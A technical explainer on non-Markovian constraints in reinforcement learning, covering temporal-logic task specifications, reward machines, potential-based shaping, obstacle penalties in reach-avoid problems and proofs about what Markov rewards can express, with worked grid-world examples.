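# Non-Markovian constraints on agents and the limits of hand-written reward functions

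## Rewards, trajectories and temporal logic

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by giving it a number, called the reward, after each action. The agent learns by trial which behaviour earns the highest total. Somebody has to write the function that computes the reward, and in the standard set-up that function uses only one step at a time, meaning where the agent was, what it did and where it ended up. Many instructions, such as "get to the charging point without driving over the flower bed" and "pick up the parcel before going to the depot", concern a whole path, and nobody can tell from the last step whether the earlier steps obeyed the rule. Such rules are called non-Markovian constraints. Since the 1990s some researchers have written them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and have computed the reward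 from the formula.

### States, policies and returns

The usual model of an agent's world is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the states that can follow. A reward function completes the problem. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) borrow a grid world from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook. It is four cells wide and three high, with one cell each of wall, goal and lava (the original has fire). In the version used here, the agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the top right and the lava is directly below the goal. The agent can move up, down, left or right and never slips. Each open cell is a state.

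A policy is a rule that picks the next action. The simplest policies depend only on the current state, so on the grid such a policy can be drawn as an arrow in every cell. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states it visits and actions it takes. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ below 1, so that a reward on the k-th step is multiplied by γᵏ⁻¹. If the agent gets 1 for entering the goal and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.9, the shortest route, which takes five moves, has a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A route of seven moves has a return of about 0.53. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, so this agent will favor shorter routes even though the designer specified no reward for speed.

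The "Markov" in "Markov decision process" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the current state, the action and sometimes the next state.

In the textbook version of the grid, entering the lava ends the run, so only a trajectory that has avoided the lava can collect the reward at the goal. This enforces the rule "reach the goal without entering the lava". If the run continues after the agent touches the lava, an agent that went in, backed out and took the top row to the goal makes the same last move as one that never went in. A Markov reward must give both agents the same reward for that move. The designer can instead penalise each entry, which produces the right behaviour in some environments and the wrong behaviour in others.

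### The coffee robot

*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) gives an early example of a reward that depends on past events. A robot's owner wants to reward it for delivering coffee only if someone asked for coffee beforehand, perhaps within the last k steps. If the state records only where the robot is and what it is carrying, requested and unrequested deliveries look identical, so a Markov reward must assign them the same number. If that number is positive, the robot can keep collecting reward by bringing unwanted coffee, and if it is zero, the robot has no reason to bring coffee at all.

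They let the reward depend on the whole sequence of states so far, R(s₀, …, sₙ), but kept the transition probabilities Markovian. Thirty years later, *Do It for HER* (2026) uses essentially the same definition, with actions included in the sequence.

The policy needs a memory too. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes a grid task in which the agent must visit the coffee machine and then the office. The agent starts at cell (4,6), steps left to the machine at (3,6), returns to (4,6) and goes down two cells to the office at (4,4), where it receives a reward of 1. An agent that goes straight down from the start reaches the same office but gets no reward, because it has not visited the machine. The agent should go left the first time it is at (4,6) and down the second time, so a policy that fixes one action per cell cannot follow this route.

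This breaks the standard algorithms because they use dynamic programming, which computes a state's value from the values of its successors. That method requires each state to have one value, however the agent got there, but cell (4,6) has two, one if the agent has coffee and one if it doesn't.

### "Markovian" depends on the state

Adding one yes-or-no variable, "a request is outstanding", to the coffee robot's state is enough to make the reward Markovian again. This changes the designer's description, but not the office, the robot or the owner's wishes. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* states the general point, calling the Markov property "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state". The state has to include everything about the past that affects the future.

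So a rule is non-Markovian only relative to a chosen set of states. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use this to fix the problem systematically. They run a reward machine alongside the environment. This is an automaton with a finite set of memory states that moves between them at each step according to what has just happened, and also outputs the rewards. Even if the rewards are non-Markovian relative to the environment's states, they are Markovian relative to the pair of environment state and memory state.

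A designer could make any reward Markovian by storing the entire trajectory in the state, but this is not much use in practice. With four moves available at each step, ten steps already allow about a million different sequences of actions. Bacchus and colleagues point out that such storage can be wasteful, since a single bit is enough to record whether the agent has ever been at the goal, while a complete record grows for as long as the agent runs. Other rewards do require a lot of memory. If the reward depends on whether some condition held exactly n steps ago, the agent has to remember whether it held at each of the last n steps, which can mean 2ⁿ versions of every state, or more than a million when n = 20. Some rewards cannot be tracked with any finite memory, and Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of counting, without limit, how many times the agent has reached a state.

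Adding memory is therefore always correct in principle, but it is hard to work out which memory to add and how much. Bacchus and colleagues thought that doing this well by hand took considerable cleverness, and they preferred to write the rule as a formula and have an algorithm construct the memory from it.

### Writing rules as formulas

Formulas are built from propositions, which are yes-or-no facts such as "at the coffee machine" or "in the lava". A labelling function maps each step to the set of propositions that hold there. The route through (4,6) becomes the sequence {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}, where the first {} means that no proposition holds at the start. Formulas can refer only to this sequence, so if the designer of an office robot forgets to include a proposition for "stepping on a decoration", no formula can protect the decorations.

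Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. It adds four operators to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). X p, "next p", means that p holds at the next step. F p, "eventually p", means that p holds now or at some later step. G p, "always p", means that p holds now and at every later step. p U q, "p until q", means that q holds at some point and that p holds at every step before then. Many papers write ◇ for F and □ for G.

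Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, show that standard reinforcement learning problems fit naturally into this language. Driving a car to the top of a hill is F top, and keeping a pole balanced on a cart is G ¬dropped. Swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is F G upright, which means "eventually, always upright". A taxi's task of collecting a passenger and then delivering her is F (collected ∧ F delivered), and the grid with the lava is ¬lava U goal.

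Small differences in a formula can change which runs satisfy it. For a warehouse robot with a target and obstacles, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses F target ∧ G ¬obstacle, which forbids obstacles throughout the run. The formula ¬obstacle U target forbids them only until the robot reaches the target. The two are equivalent if the run ends when the robot reaches the target, but not otherwise. Similarly, F (q ∧ F p) requires a visit to q and a visit to p at the same time or later, but it also permits an earlier visit to p. To rule that out, a designer could write (¬p U q) ∧ F p.

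A trajectory either satisfies a formula or fails it, so the natural score for a policy is its satisfaction probability, the probability that it produces a satisfying trajectory. A policy that reaches the goal without first touching lava nine times in ten scores 0.9 on ¬lava U goal whether those successful runs take five moves or five hundred, although the discounted return would differ between the two cases.

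Three relatives of LTL come up often. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) analyses LTL over finite trajectories, which keeps the same formulas but applies "always" and "eventually" only up to the last step. Past-looking LTL replaces the forward-looking operators with "previously", "once", "always so far" and "since", so the truth of a formula depends only on what has already happened. Signal temporal logic adds numerical comparisons and intervals of real time.

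Some temporal logic formulas change meaning on finite trajectories. On an infinite trajectory, G F p means that p keeps recurring forever, which makes it a sensible way to tell a robot to patrol. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trajectory, G F p and F G p both mean only that p holds at the last step. A robot could therefore satisfy G F p by finishing in the right place without patrolling. The formula G (request → F answer) still means that every request eventually gets an answer.

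Bacchus and colleagues chose the past-looking version because an agent should be rewarded for what it has already done. In their scheme, each formula has a reward attached, and the agent receives it at every step where the formula is true. The designer must therefore specify exactly what counts as reaching the goal. If the reward is attached to "goal", the agent receives it at every step it spends there and may never leave. Attaching it to "goal, and never before now" rewards only the first arrival. Similarly, for the coffee robot, "delivery, and once a request" rewards every delivery after the first request, so the robot can keep earning rewards all day from a single morning order. Their tighter formula requires that there has been no delivery since the last request. They can also reward speed by attaching separate rewards to delivery within one, two and three steps, so that a robot that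 delivers within one step receives all three.

In *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, Maler and Ničković give a typical signal temporal logic rule from electronics, which says that after a trigger, a signal must fall below 1 in absolute value within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. Checking this rule can involve 900 time units of the signal. Such rules are demanding for a learning agent. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) evaluates them using a record of how the environment has evolved, and *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that when designers add recent states to the current one, the timing in the formula determines how many they need.

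Most everyday rules need far less, as the following table shows. F≤k means "now or within the next k steps", which plain LTL can express by repeating X.

| Rule | Formula | What the agent has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter lava | G ¬lava | Whether it has entered lava yet (one bit) |
| Reach the goal without having entered lava | ¬lava U goal | The same bit, until it reaches the goal; then only that it succeeded |
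| Visit q, then p | F (q ∧ F p) | Whether it has visited q yet (one bit), until it reaches p; then only that it succeeded |
| Answer every request | G (request → F answer) | Whether a request is outstanding (one bit) |
| Answer every request within k steps | G (request → F≤k answer) | The age of the oldest outstanding request, or that there is none, or that a deadline has passed (k + 2 memory states) |

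The first rule is a borderline case. The current state shows whether the agent is in lava, so penalizing every entry requires no memory. But that penalty accumulates with each entry, while the rule treats one entry the same as fifty. Penalizing only the first entry requires including the bit in the agent's state.

Tracking requests takes little memory under these formulas because one answer settles every earlier request. If each request needs its own answer, the agent has to count the unanswered ones, and no finite automaton can do this when their number is unbounded. LTL also cannot express some conditions that finite automata can track. De Giacomo and Vardi note that over finite trajectories it cannot express the condition that a trajectory has even length, which an automaton can track with two memory states.

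### Two jobs for one number

A reward function defines the task, by determining which policy is best, and guides learning, by giving the agent feedback before it has ever succeeded. Abel and colleagues, who credit the distinction to Sorg, call rewards that guide learning "bread crumbs". Jothimurugan and colleagues see mixing the two functions as the basic difficulty with writing rewards by hand. Sutton and Barto advise against mixing them. They recommend rewarding a chess program for winning and not for taking pieces, because otherwise it may learn to take pieces and lose the game.

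Designers add small intermediate rewards anyway, since an agent that gets nothing until it succeeds may wander for a very long time. This is called reward shaping, and it can change the task by accident. In the earlier grid, with 1 for entering the goal and γ = 0.9, a designer might add 0.3 for every move that brings the agent closer. From the cell to the left of the goal, stepping in is worth 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. Stepping back earns nothing, and stepping forward again earns another 0.3. Repeating these two moves forever is worth 0.27 / (1 − 0.81), about 1.42, so the best policy is now to stay near the goal and never enter it.

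In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a potential Φ, and a move from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Along a trajectory these extras cancel, so their total depends only on where the agent started. On the grid, let the potential be −0.3 times the distance to the goal. Entering the goal still earns 1.3, but a step back now earns −0.24 and the next step forward earns 0.33, so hovering forever earns a discounted total of 0.3. Entering the goal therefore earns exactly 1 more than hovering, which is the reward the designer originally put on the goal. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that do not have this form.

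A temporal formula can specify which trajectories are acceptable, but on its own it does very little to help an agent learn to produce them. It evaluates each trajectory only as a whole, and a warehouse robot that gets feedback only on arrival may have to explore for a long time before it learns anything. A trained agent that drives through lava may therefore have failed for either of two reasons. The best policy under its reward may cross the lava, in which case more training will only make the agent better at crossing it. Or the reward may be sound, and the agent never found the policy that maximises it.

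## When a penalty for hitting obstacles works and when it fails

The usual way to keep an agent away from obstacles is to reduce its reward whenever it touches one or comes too close. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, does this for an arm reaching for a target near an obstacle. At every step, each link of the arm that is closer to the obstacle than a threshold τ adds a penalty proportional to 1 − d/τ, where d is the link's distance from the obstacle. These penalties add up over time, so if one link stays at half the threshold distance for ten steps, the arm loses five times as much reward as it would for a single step of contact, although only the contact breaks the rule "don't touch the obstacle".

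In a reach-avoid task, the agent has to reach a goal without entering any forbidden state. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* that most safe-learning methods build the goal into the reward, and that trading the goal off against penalties or cost limits takes careful tuning. Tuning finds a penalty that works in some environments, but in others no penalty works, however large.

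### "Never" is not a sum

A path has two cells, each either clear (c) or bad (b). Under the rule "never enter a bad cell", the path cc succeeds and the paths cb, bc and bb fail equally. A score that matches the rule must therefore give cb, bc and bb the same total and give cc a higher one. If each clear cell adds x to the total and each bad cell adds y, then cb and bb have the same total only if x + y = y + y, which means x = y. But then cc has that total too, so no such score exists.

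Neither discounting nor letting the values change from step to step helps. Because cb and bb differ only in their first cell, comparing them still forces the two first-step values to be equal, and comparing bc with bb does the same for the second step. A reward that also depends on the next cell can separate these four paths, but it fails on paths of three cells for the same kind of reason.

A designer may not care whether the failures tie, as long as the clean path scores highest. A penalty of 1 per bad cell achieves that, since cc scores 0, cb and bc score −1, and bb scores −2. More generally, suppose an environment has finitely many states and actions, and some policy is certain to avoid the bad states. Only finitely many policies fix one action per state, and each of these that might hit a bad state has a positive expected number of hits. A large enough penalty therefore makes every such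 risky policy score lower than the one that never hits a bad state.

The ties start to matter when every option carries some risk. Suppose the agent can either take the path cb for certain or accept a gamble that gives bb with probability q and cc otherwise. Under the rule, the gamble is better for every q below 1, because only the gamble can succeed. With the penalty, the certain path scores −1 and the gamble scores −2q on average, so the agent accepts the gamble only if q is below one half. If the bad outcome lasted n cells instead of two, q would have to be below 1/n.

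### A choice between two risks

Littman and colleagues give an example in which a bad outcome can last forever. The agent chooses once between two actions. Action a₁ always leads through a bad state, b₁, for one step and then to the goal. Action a₂ leads through a clear state to the goal with probability 1 − p, but with probability p it leads to another bad state, b₂, which the agent can never leave. The task is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal without entering a bad state, written ¬bad U goal. That probability is 0 for a₁ and 1 − p for a₂, so a₂ is the right choice whenever p is below 1.

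Now suppose the designer pays 1 for reaching the goal and charges r for every step in a bad state, with discount factor γ. An agent that takes a₁ pays r on its first step and reaches the goal on its second, so its return is γ − r. An agent that takes a₂ and gets through has a return of γ. If it slips, it pays r + γr + γ²r + …, which adds up to r/(1 − γ). The expected return of a₂ is therefore (1 − p)γ − pr/(1 − γ), and this is higher than γ − r when

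r × (1 − γ − p)/(1 − γ) > pγ.

If p is below 1 − γ, the left side grows with r, and the agent chooses a₂ as long as

r > pγ(1 − γ)/(1 − γ − p).

With γ = 0.8 and p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 makes the agent choose a₂. At p = 0.19, the penalty has to be above 3.04. At p = 0.2, the left side is zero whatever r is, and for larger p it is negative for every positive r. So at p = 0.3, no positive r makes the agent choose a₂. Only values below −0.48 work, and Littman and colleagues point out in a footnote that these would amount to rewarding the agent for bumping into things.

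This happens because the return depends on the expected number of steps in bad states, with later steps counting for less. Action a₁ leads to exactly one such step. Being stuck forever counts as 1/(1 − γ) steps, or five when γ = 0.8, so a₂ leads to 5p on average. When p = 0.3 this is 1.5, so increasing the penalty only makes a₂ look worse. Changing the reward for the goal doesn't help, because it only rescales a threshold that already exists. A lower discount factor would help, but designers often want the agent to look far ahead. With γ = 0.99, being stuck counts as 100 bad steps, so no penalty works once the slip probability reaches 1%.

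### Which rewards the example rules out

A Markov reward function can still make the desired behaviour optimal at p = 0.3, although Littman and colleagues write that this has become impossible. Their calculation assumes that both bad states carry the same penalty, which a Markov reward doesn't require. Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 1 for the step in b₁ and 0.2 for each step in b₂. Being stuck in b₂ forever then carries a total penalty of 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1, the same as passing through b₁ once. At p = 0.3, the expected return is 0.56 − 0.3 = 0.26 for a₂ and 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 for a₁, so the agent makes the right choice. A designer who already knew that a₂ was the right choice could also reward the agent directly for taking it.

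But both fixes require knowledge of the environment. To set the two penalties, the designer must know that the agent can leave b₁ but not b₂, and if someone later builds a ramp out of b₂, the penalty there will be wrong. Littman and colleagues wanted to avoid this dependence on the environment. They compare a reward function to a program and the environment to its input, and they want the same program to work on every input. Their example shows that no single penalty for "bad" gives the right behaviour in every environment, but not that Markov rewards fail in this one. The general theorems about what such rewards cannot express rest on other arguments. Littman and colleagues concede that the example is perhaps a bit contrived, though they report seeing the same problem in large and natural state spaces.

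### Ending the run, or remembering the hit

A simpler repair is to end the run as soon as the agent enters a bad state, as in the textbook grid. Action a₁ then earns −r and never gets to the goal, while a₂ earns (1 − p)γ − pr on average. Action a₂ therefore earns (1 − p)(γ + r) more than a₁, which is positive for every p below 1, even if the penalty is zero. The designer doesn't need to know p or which bad states are traps.

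If the run has to continue, the designer can get the same result by adding an "already hit" bit to the state. Littman and colleagues describe using the bit to charge a penalty on the first hit and nothing afterwards. On its own, this is not enough. With a once-only penalty, a₁ still collects the goal reward after passing through b₁, so its return is γ − r, against (1 − p)γ − pr for a₂. The agent chooses a₂ only if r is above pγ/(1 − p), which again depends on p. The reward also has to withhold the payment for the goal once the bit is set. The formal version of their method, a variant of LTL whose operators expire at random, does this, because any visit to a bad state leads to permanent failure. (They write that an agent using it will choose a₁ whatever the value of p, but by their own calculation a₁ never succeeds, so they must mean a₂.)

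The table gives the penalties that make the agent choose a₂ when γ = 0.8.

| Probability of getting stuck (p) | Penalty for every step in a bad state | Penalty for the first hit only, goal still pays | First hit ends the run or cancels the goal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.16 | above 0.09 | any, including 0 |
| 0.19 | above 3.04 | above 0.19 | any, including 0 |
| 0.3 | none works | above 0.34 | any, including 0 |
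| 0.9 | none works | above 7.2 | any, including 0 |

In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) turn this repair into a general method. They end each training run when the agent violates a constraint, and prove that if the reward for ending this way is low enough, the best policy is the same as in the original constrained problem. Ending runs early can also reduce the amount of training data needed, because the agent doesn't have to explore the forbidden region. In the deterministic case they analyse, with 400 forbidden states out of 1,000, the worst-case loss during learning is at least 1.66 times as large without early termination as with it. However, an agent whose runs keep ending near the start sees little of the rest of the environment, which Sun and colleagues regard as the main obstacle for standard algorithms.

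Their condition that the final reward be low enough matters when the agent has other costs. Otherwise, an agent with a cost for every step may crash early to save fuel. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, work out how large the penalty must be. Each action has a cost, and if the agent reaches a state from which it can't reach the goal, it receives a one-time penalty D and the process stops. In their example, one action costs 1 and leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability, while another costs 3 and always leads to the goal. With D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3. The agent chooses the risky action if D is below 4 and the safe one if D is above 4.

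Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem of this kind has such a threshold, above which the best policies all maximise the probability of reaching the goal. The threshold depends on the environment. In the example, the safe action costs 2 more and raises the chance of success by 0.5, so the threshold is 2/0.5 = 4. If it raised the chance by only 0.01, D would have to be above 200. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D, although they think it is usually easy to guess. They guessed 500 for 21 benchmark planning problems, and this was high enough every time. Their planner had a full model of each environment, but an agent that learns by trial doesn't have one.

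A penalty can also be too high. Suppose the agent receives 0 for waiting, 1 for reaching the goal and −r for a collision, and its best attempt reaches the goal 70% of the time and otherwise ends in a collision. Ignoring discounting, the attempt's expected reward is 0.7 − 0.3r, which is negative if r is above about 2.3. The best policy is then to wait forever, which has no chance of satisfying "reach the goal without a collision". In the model of Kolobov and colleagues, giving up carries the same penalty as a dead end, so the agent gains nothing by waiting.

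In a reach-avoid task with no other objectives, the designer can leave out the collision penalty. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, all other rewards are 0 and a collision ends the run, the expected undiscounted return equals the probability of reaching the goal without a collision. Discounting breaks this equality. With γ = 0.9, a five-move route that succeeds 70% of the time is worth 0.7 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.46, while a ten-move route that always succeeds is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so the agent takes the risky route. Pan and colleagues argue that tuning γ cannot remove this effect in long tasks, and correct for it by estimating the average discount over successful runs.

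### Memory in the score and memory in the behaviour

The "already hit" bit changes how the designer scores the agent, but the agent doesn't necessarily need the bit to behave well. *Sampling-based Approximations with Quantitative Performance for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem* (Haesaert, Babuska and Abate, 2014) shows the difference for tasks with a time limit. It defines success as a sum with one term for each step. The term for step j is a product of 0s and 1s, one for each step up to j, and it equals 1 only if the agent is at the goal on step j and was in a safe, non-goal state on every earlier step. Entering a forbidden state once makes every later term zero, whereas in an ordinary return a later success can make up for an earlier hit.

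The score therefore depends on the whole trajectory, but the best action depends only on the current state and the number of steps remaining. Haesaert and colleagues compute the best policy by working backwards from the deadline. For each state and each number of steps remaining, they choose the action with the highest expected value of the next state. That value is 1 if the next state is the goal, 0 if it is forbidden, and otherwise the best probability of success from there with one step fewer. Earlier steps don't matter because an agent that has not yet hit anything should maximise its chance of success from where it is now. If it has hit something, the task has already failed and no action makes any difference, so it can follow the same policy.

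Without a deadline, the policy doesn't need to depend on the time. If the designer treats obstacles as states that the agent can never leave, the reach-avoid task reduces to reaching the goal. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) cites the classical result that a policy with one fixed action for each state can achieve the highest possible probability of reaching a goal. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2018) gives the corresponding result for a class of formulas that includes "until", and credits it to Baier and Katoen.

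Other tasks require the agent itself to remember something. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of going from a state s to a state t and then back to s. If a single cell, m, lies between them, the agent has to leave m toward t on its first visit and toward s on its second, so no policy that fixes one action per cell can succeed. The route through the coffee machine to the office also requires leaving the same cell in two different directions.

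Jothimurugan and colleagues say that no reward based on the current state and action can express this task, because the right reward for a step depends on whether the agent is on its way out or back. With no time limit, an agent without memory could eventually get to t and later back to s with probability 1 by tossing a coin each time it is in m, but a Markov reward can't make this the only optimal policy. If tossing a coin in m is optimal, both moves from m must be equally good, so always moving towards t is optimal too, and that policy never gets back to s. If the agent has only the minimum of four moves and goes towards t from m with probability q, it succeeds with probability q(1 − q), which is at most one quarter, whereas an agent with one bit of memory always succeeds.

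An agent avoiding obstacles may need to remember whether it has hit one if its actions still matter after a hit. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier formulation by Ávila and Junca in which the agent can enter a forbidden state and still reach the target. The designer maximises the probability of reaching the target while capping the probability of ever entering a forbidden state. An agent that has not hit anything may do better to detour around an obstacle. After a hit, further hits make no difference to the cap, so the agent can take the shorter route through the obstacle. The best action in a cell can therefore depend on whether the agent has already hit something. Omidi and colleagues note that Ávila and Junca's policies depend only on the current state once that state includes a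 bit recording past hits, and that the bit is unnecessary if a hit ends the run.

Sun and colleagues consider it unnecessary for an agent to learn how to proceed after a violation, because an ideal policy never commits one. This is reasonable when a safe policy exists and the agent can find it. But a household robot that has knocked over a vase still has to do something next. If the best response is to fetch someone, the robot has to remember knocking the vase over or be able to see the pieces.

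### Capping the risk

A cap on the probability of hitting an obstacle can require memory even if every hit ends the run. Omidi and colleagues prove this with an example whose three states are a start, a goal and an obstacle. At the start, the agent can wait or make an attempt. If each attempt leads to the goal with probability 0.09, to the obstacle with probability 0.01, and otherwise back to the start, an agent that keeps trying reaches the goal 90% of the time and hits the obstacle 10% of the time.

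Suppose the designer caps the probability of a hit at 9%. A policy that depends only on the current state chooses with the same probabilities each time the agent is at the start. If it gives the agent any chance of trying, the agent will eventually reach the goal or hit the obstacle, and the probability of a hit will be 10%. The only such policy that respects the cap is to wait forever, which never reaches the goal. But the agent could instead decide once, at the beginning, to keep trying with probability 0.9 or wait forever with probability 0.1. It would then hit the obstacle 9% of the time and reach the goal 81% of the time. By changing the numbers, Omidi and colleagues can bring this gap in the chance of reaching the goal as close to 100 percentage points as they like.

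The current state is not enough for this agent to decide how to act. It has to either remember the result of its own coin toss, rather than anything that happened in the environment, or follow a schedule in which the probability of an attempt depends on the time.

The gap is much smaller in a more realistic problem. Omidi and colleagues simulate a ship crossing a river to a port in random winds, with an island and the banks as obstacles and a patch of shallow water where the ship can anchor safely. When the chance of hitting an obstacle is capped at about 6.8%, the ship reaches the port 16.0% of the time if it can switch once between two policies, and 13.8% of the time under the current-state policy they construct from the same solution. This was the largest relative difference among the 12 caps they tested, and several caps showed no difference. With a cap of 35%, both policies reach the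 port 66.9% of the time, because the best unrestricted policy already stays within the cap. They also prove that a current-state policy is enough if the agent has to stay safe but has no goal to reach.

### In what sense obstacle avoidance is non-Markovian

The description of obstacle avoidance as "often non-Markovian" is fair if it refers to the score and the run continues after contact. A Markov reward can handle a fixed obstacle in a simulator that resets after every crash. But if a robot can scrape a table leg and carry on to the kitchen, scoring "get to the kitchen without touching anything" requires one extra bit to record whether it has touched anything. The robot can still usually choose its actions well without that bit.

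Moving obstacles complicate this, because the same position can be safe at one step and forbidden at the next. *Reach-avoid semi-Markov decision processes with time-varying obstacles* (2025) points out that making obstacles inescapable works when the set of obstacles is fixed but not when it changes at each step. If the changes follow a known timetable, the designer can add the step number to the state and treat each forbidden combination of position and step as a fixed obstacle. If the obstacles are people walking around, the state has to include where they are, and perhaps also where they are heading. A bit for past hits would not supply this information, because it records what the agent has done, not where the obstacles are.

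When a rule allows a limited number of hits, the agent's behaviour must also depend on how many it has used. Suppose a delivery robot may bump into furniture at most three times per shift. At a narrow gap, it may be worth squeezing through if the robot has two bumps left, but not if it has none. Sun and colleagues separate such "budget" tasks from tasks like crossing a room with lava, where the limit is zero. They add the remaining budget and the remaining time to the state for a budget task, and nothing for the lava task. In their experiments, they often treated budget tasks as if the limit were zero, which worked well on most of the standard benchmarks they used. This cannot work if every route to the goal involves at least one bump.

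## What has been proved about the limits of Markov rewards

To prove that no Markov reward works for a task, one has to rule out every such reward, because a designer whose penalty fails can always try a different one. Researchers have published such proofs since 2021, mostly to test what Richard Sutton in 2004 called the reward hypothesis. It holds that pursuing any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". The researchers do not all mean the same thing by the phrase.

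### Acceptable policies and rankings

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who will maximise whatever reward she gives him. Alice can describe her task by listing the policies she would accept, ranking policies, or ranking trajectories. Her rankings may leave some pairs uncompared. The policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state.

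A Markov reward expresses a list of acceptable policies if they all have the same expected return from the start state and every other policy has a lower one. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in return, as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. A Markov reward expresses a ranking of policies if their expected returns follow the order of the ranking.

For each of these ways of describing a task, Abel and colleagues prove that there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward expresses. One small example proves this for all of them. Its environment has two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2, and the task is to take each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this, one taking action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right, and the other doing the reverse.

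Suppose that either action always moves the agent to the other state. Let action 1 pay x₁ on the left and y₁ on the right, and let action 2 pay x₂ and y₂. An agent that starts on the left, takes action i there and takes action j on the right has the return

Vᵢⱼ = (xᵢ + γyⱼ) / (1 − γ²).

It follows that V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂. The two acceptable policies have the same combined return as the two unacceptable ones, so at least one acceptable policy has a return no higher than that of an unacceptable one. If the designer makes the acceptable policies optimal, the unacceptable ones become optimal too. Abel and colleagues note that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities does not help.

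An agent needs no memory to do this task, since both acceptable policies depend only on the current state. But the reward scores each choice separately, while the correct choice on one side depends on the choice on the other. If the state also records the agent's previous action, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the new action differs from the previous one. The acceptable policies then receive 1 on every step after the first, and the other two policies receive nothing.

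Another of their examples is a grid world in which the agent should always move in the same direction, whichever it is. If the agent can start in any cell, and "always up" and "always right" are both optimal, then up and right are both optimal moves in every cell, so an agent that zigzags between them is also optimal. Here too, recording the previous move solves the problem.

### Finding a reward, or finding that there is none

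Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that, given an environment and a task, either returns a Markov reward that expresses the task or reports that none exists. For each policy, it computes the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. The return is therefore linear in the rewards, so "this policy beats that one by at least ε" is a linear inequality. A linear program then finds the rewards that maximize ε. If the maximum is positive, those rewards express the task, and otherwise no Markov reward does.

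Comparing every pair of policies would take too long, because even ten states with four actions each allow more than a million policies. Given a list of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares them only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because an agent can improve any policy that is not optimal by changing its action in one state at a time. A series of such improvements from an unacceptable policy to an optimal, acceptable one must include a neighbour. So if the acceptable policies beat all the neighbours, they beat every other unacceptable policy.

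The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it needs the exact transition probabilities and a list of the acceptable policies. A designer who has both could usually program the agent directly, so the algorithm is more useful for studying rewards than for writing them.

Abel and colleagues used the algorithm on the grid world with the lava, with a 35% chance that the agent slips sideways. They accepted only two policies, both extremely cautious. Next to the lava, the agent chooses moves that cannot take it into the lava even if it slips, and it relies on slipping to make progress. The algorithm found a Markov reward for these policies, and a standard learning algorithm quickly learned one of them from that reward. Under the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the lava, the agent learned slightly different policies. So a Markov reward can express very careful behaviour around a fixed hazard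 if the designer has a map.

They measured how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random lists of acceptable policies per setting in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. The settings varied in the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the environment, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed. In nearly every setting, some of the lists had no suitable Markov reward. More lists had one under the looser version, and fewer did when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

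Abel and colleagues take this as evidence that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived cases. But it is weak evidence about the tasks people actually set, because designers don't choose acceptable policies at random. Two policies drawn at random usually differ in several states, and a Markov reward that makes both optimal also makes mixtures of the two optimal.

### One reward for several environments

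The algorithm can also look for one reward that works in several environments, by combining their inequalities. Abel and colleagues prove that no such reward may exist, even if each environment has a suitable one. In their example, the agent starts in room A or room B with equal probability and should take action 1 in A and action 2 in B. In one environment, action 1 means "stay" and action 2 means "switch rooms", so an agent that does this ends up in A and stays there. In the other environment the meanings are swapped, and it ends up in B. If the reward depends only on the room, it has to be higher for A in the first environment and higher for B in the second.

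This example does not work if the reward can depend on the action. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for action 1 in A and for action 2 in B, and this reward is correct in both environments. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only rewards on states, and suspect that similar cases exist for other Markov rewards.

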